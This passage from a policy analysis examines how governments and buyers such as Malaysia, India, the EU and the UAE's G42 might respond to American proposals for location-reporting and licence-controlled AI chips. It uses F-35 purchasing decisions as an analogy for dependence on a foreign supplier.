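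Looser controls for chips that report their location might suit Malaysia better than the new licences. But BIS has not offered looser controls, and location reports would not address its complaint about remote use.

Singapore was more cautious in public. Its ministries said in a joint statement that they were studying the measure (AsiaOne, *US chip export control*, 2026). A government spokesperson said the government did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to get around other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, 2026). A government with this view should have little objection in principle to a check that finds smugglers. However, the statement was about companies that break the rules, and a mechanism in every chip would also apply to companies that follow them.

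### Buyers with something to fall back on

Helberg hopes that G42's system will spread through Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries cooperating on supply chains for chips and minerals. Japan, South Korea and Singapore took part in its launch in December 2025, according to the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026), and India has since joined. Membership shows that these governments want to be inside the American supply chain, but it does not commit any of them to accepting tracked chips.

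South Korea and India are also preparing for possible interruptions in their chip supply. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 GPUs to South Korea's government and largest companies, while the government was backing local designers of AI chips such as Rebellions and FuriosaAI. India's technology minister said in early 2025 that the country would have its own GPU within three to five years, while the government subsidised access to thousands of imported ones. Both countries had reasons to do this even without governance mechanisms in the chips, since they want industries of their own and remember other shortages.

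India has shown its distrust of foreign remote control more directly. Since April 2025 it has required makers of internet-connected security cameras to submit their hardware, software and source code to government-approved laboratories, mostly out of fear of China. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on the refiner. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within about ten days. Indian officials considering an operating licence for AI chips would therefore already have an example of an American company cutting off service to an Indian one. It is less clear that they would see a location check the same way, because nobody could have used one to stop Nayara's email.

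### Europe buys while it worries

European politicians often call for technological sovereignty, but Europe's most powerful supercomputer in 2025, JUPITER in Germany, ran on about 24,000 Nvidia chips. In a joint statement with the United States in August 2025, the European Union said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. It also planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones to keep technology from leaking to "destinations of concern", and the United States would try to make the exports easier once it had done so. The statement is not binding and mentions no mechanism in the chips, but in it the EU accepted the kind of bargain that supporters of location checks describe.

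Europe is spending much less on alternatives. A European project to design processors for supercomputers and AI started in March 2025 with €240 million, less than a hundredth of the planned chip purchases. The EU's larger programme, a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, would pay mainly for data centres. For some years, most of their chips will have to come from American companies. Kellerman quotes the EU's auditors as calling for "an urgent reality check" on its plan to double Europe's share of chip manufacturing.

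The EU's proposed cybersecurity law would count remote control as a risk. In October 2025 the Commission also published a scale for grading the cloud services it buys. A service under the exclusive control of companies outside the EU gets the lowest grade, and the highest requires complete European control with no critical foreign dependency. A cloud built on Nvidia chips would already struggle to get the highest grade, and could not get it if the chips needed an American licence to run.

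Europeans could also point to an incident at the International Criminal Court in The Hague. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the court's chief prosecutor had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States put him under sanctions. Microsoft said that it had never stopped serving the court as a whole. Later that year the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source alternative, which it could do because the alternative already existed and was good enough for office work.

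### The fighter jet without a kill switch

The F-35, an American fighter jet that about twenty countries fly or have ordered, is a useful test of whether buyers worry about dependence even without evidence of a kill switch. In March 2025, after Washington suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine, rumours spread in Europe that the Pentagon could disable the jets remotely. The Pentagon denied it, and Kellerman agrees that no such switch exists. But he quotes a report by Farrell and Newman in which a former American defence official describes a "kill chain" that the United States essentially controls. The jets need maintenance, software updates and intelligence for mapping and targeting, all of which Washington could block. Without this support, a jet could still take off, but its information about enemy defences would become increasingly outdated.

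As a warning about chips, CSIS cites Spain, Portugal and Switzerland as allies that reconsidered the F-35 because of American control through software, rising costs and a wish for autonomy. The warning is weaker when each country's reasons are considered separately.

| Country | Earlier position | What it did | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | No order | Minister questioned buying it, March 2025 | American unpredictability, possible limits on use and parts |
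| Spain | No order, money set aside | Dropped the option, August 2025 | Preference for spending in Europe |
| Switzerland | 36 ordered | Chose to buy fewer if necessary, December 2025 | Cost |
| Canada | 88 planned, 16 paid for | Began a review, March 2025 | Changed relations with Washington |
| Denmark | 27 ordered | Decided to buy 16 more, October 2025 | Need for more combat aircraft |
| Britain | 48 of another version ordered | Decided to buy 12, June 2025 | Role in NATO's nuclear mission |
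| UAE | Negotiating for 50 | Suspended talks, December 2021 | Cost, technical requirements and "sovereign operational restrictions" |

Of these seven, only Switzerland moved to cut a firm order, and it did so to stay within its budget. Portugal and Spain had not ordered any. Portugal's minister gave dependence as a reason, and fear of it surely lay behind Canada's review. The worry is real, but it affected purchases less than the headlines suggested.

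Denmark bought more F-35s even while Trump was demanding Greenland, part of the Danish kingdom, and after the chairman of the Danish parliament's defence committee had said publicly that he regretted choosing the jet. Denmark already had the pilots, mechanics and bases for the F-35, and a second type of fighter would have needed its own. A data centre with years of software written for Nvidia chips is in a similar position.

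The UAE's suspension of fighter jet talks with the United States in 2021 may be the most instructive case for AI chips, because the same government later let G42 offer Washington a continuous view of its computing clusters. In the talks, the UAE objected to American restrictions on how it could operate the aircraft. It had ordered 80 Rafale fighters from France less than two weeks before suspending the talks, whereas no one sells a comparable alternative to American AI chips. The comparison is also imperfect because cost was an issue in the talks and a fighter jet matters more to sovereignty than a rented computer. But the case fits the pattern in telecom equipment, where suspicion mattered most when buyers could turn to another seller.

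Two other F-35 buyers show the range of possible terms. Israel negotiated the right to install its own electronic-warfare systems and maintain the jets at home, which is about as close to shared control as any F-35 customer has come. Turkey was a partner in the programme until 2019, when it took delivery of a Russian air-defence system. The United States expelled it and kept the jets Turkey had already paid for, which required no kill switch because the jets were still in US possession.

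### Terms on paper and terms in silicon

Nearly all the conditions that buyers have accepted since 2025 are in contracts, licences or government agreements. Governments can renegotiate these terms without touching the hardware. In January 2025 the UAE faced a cap on its imports of American AI chips. Washington abandoned that rule in May, approved 35,000 chips for G42 in November and dropped the licence requirement altogether the following July. Malaysia's position got worse over the same period, with no change to the chips in either case.

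If G42 fails to become an American company by 6 April 2027 and BIS does not renew its approval, it will need a licence to receive more chips, but it can keep running the ones in its data centres while it disputes the decision. If those chips had operating licences that expired on the same date, up to 35,000 of them would stop. G42 would have to accept whatever terms Washington offered before the deadline or lose the use of those chips. Operating licences would therefore leave a buyer far less room to bargain, even if the requirement to become an American company were worded the same way.

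The supplier has the opposite complaint about contracts, that a buyer can break them. A smuggler who signs a false declaration has already decided to break the contract. A contract also binds only the parties to it, whereas a built-in mechanism stays in the chip when it changes hands. American law tries to make up for this by also applying to later owners. Under the November 2026 rule, an owner who starts renting too much computing power to Chinese companies may need a licence even if he had no part in the original export. But BIS has to find out about the rentals first, and a chip that reports its location or its work would help.

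Some conditions set by written agreement are more intrusive than pings, the mildest built-in mechanism. India let outsiders monitor its weather computer, and G42 screens its staff to American standards. A government might reasonably prefer pings to either of these if it could also get the arrangement changed later.

A contract could make that easier. The supplier might agree to use location data only to investigate diversion, to delete it after a year, and to stop requesting it once the chip was five years old. These promises would probably satisfy many buyers on location checks, because they would lose some privacy if the supplier broke them. For an operating licence, the buyer would also want the promise built into the chip, as a long licence that nobody could revoke, which would leave Washington with little leverage.
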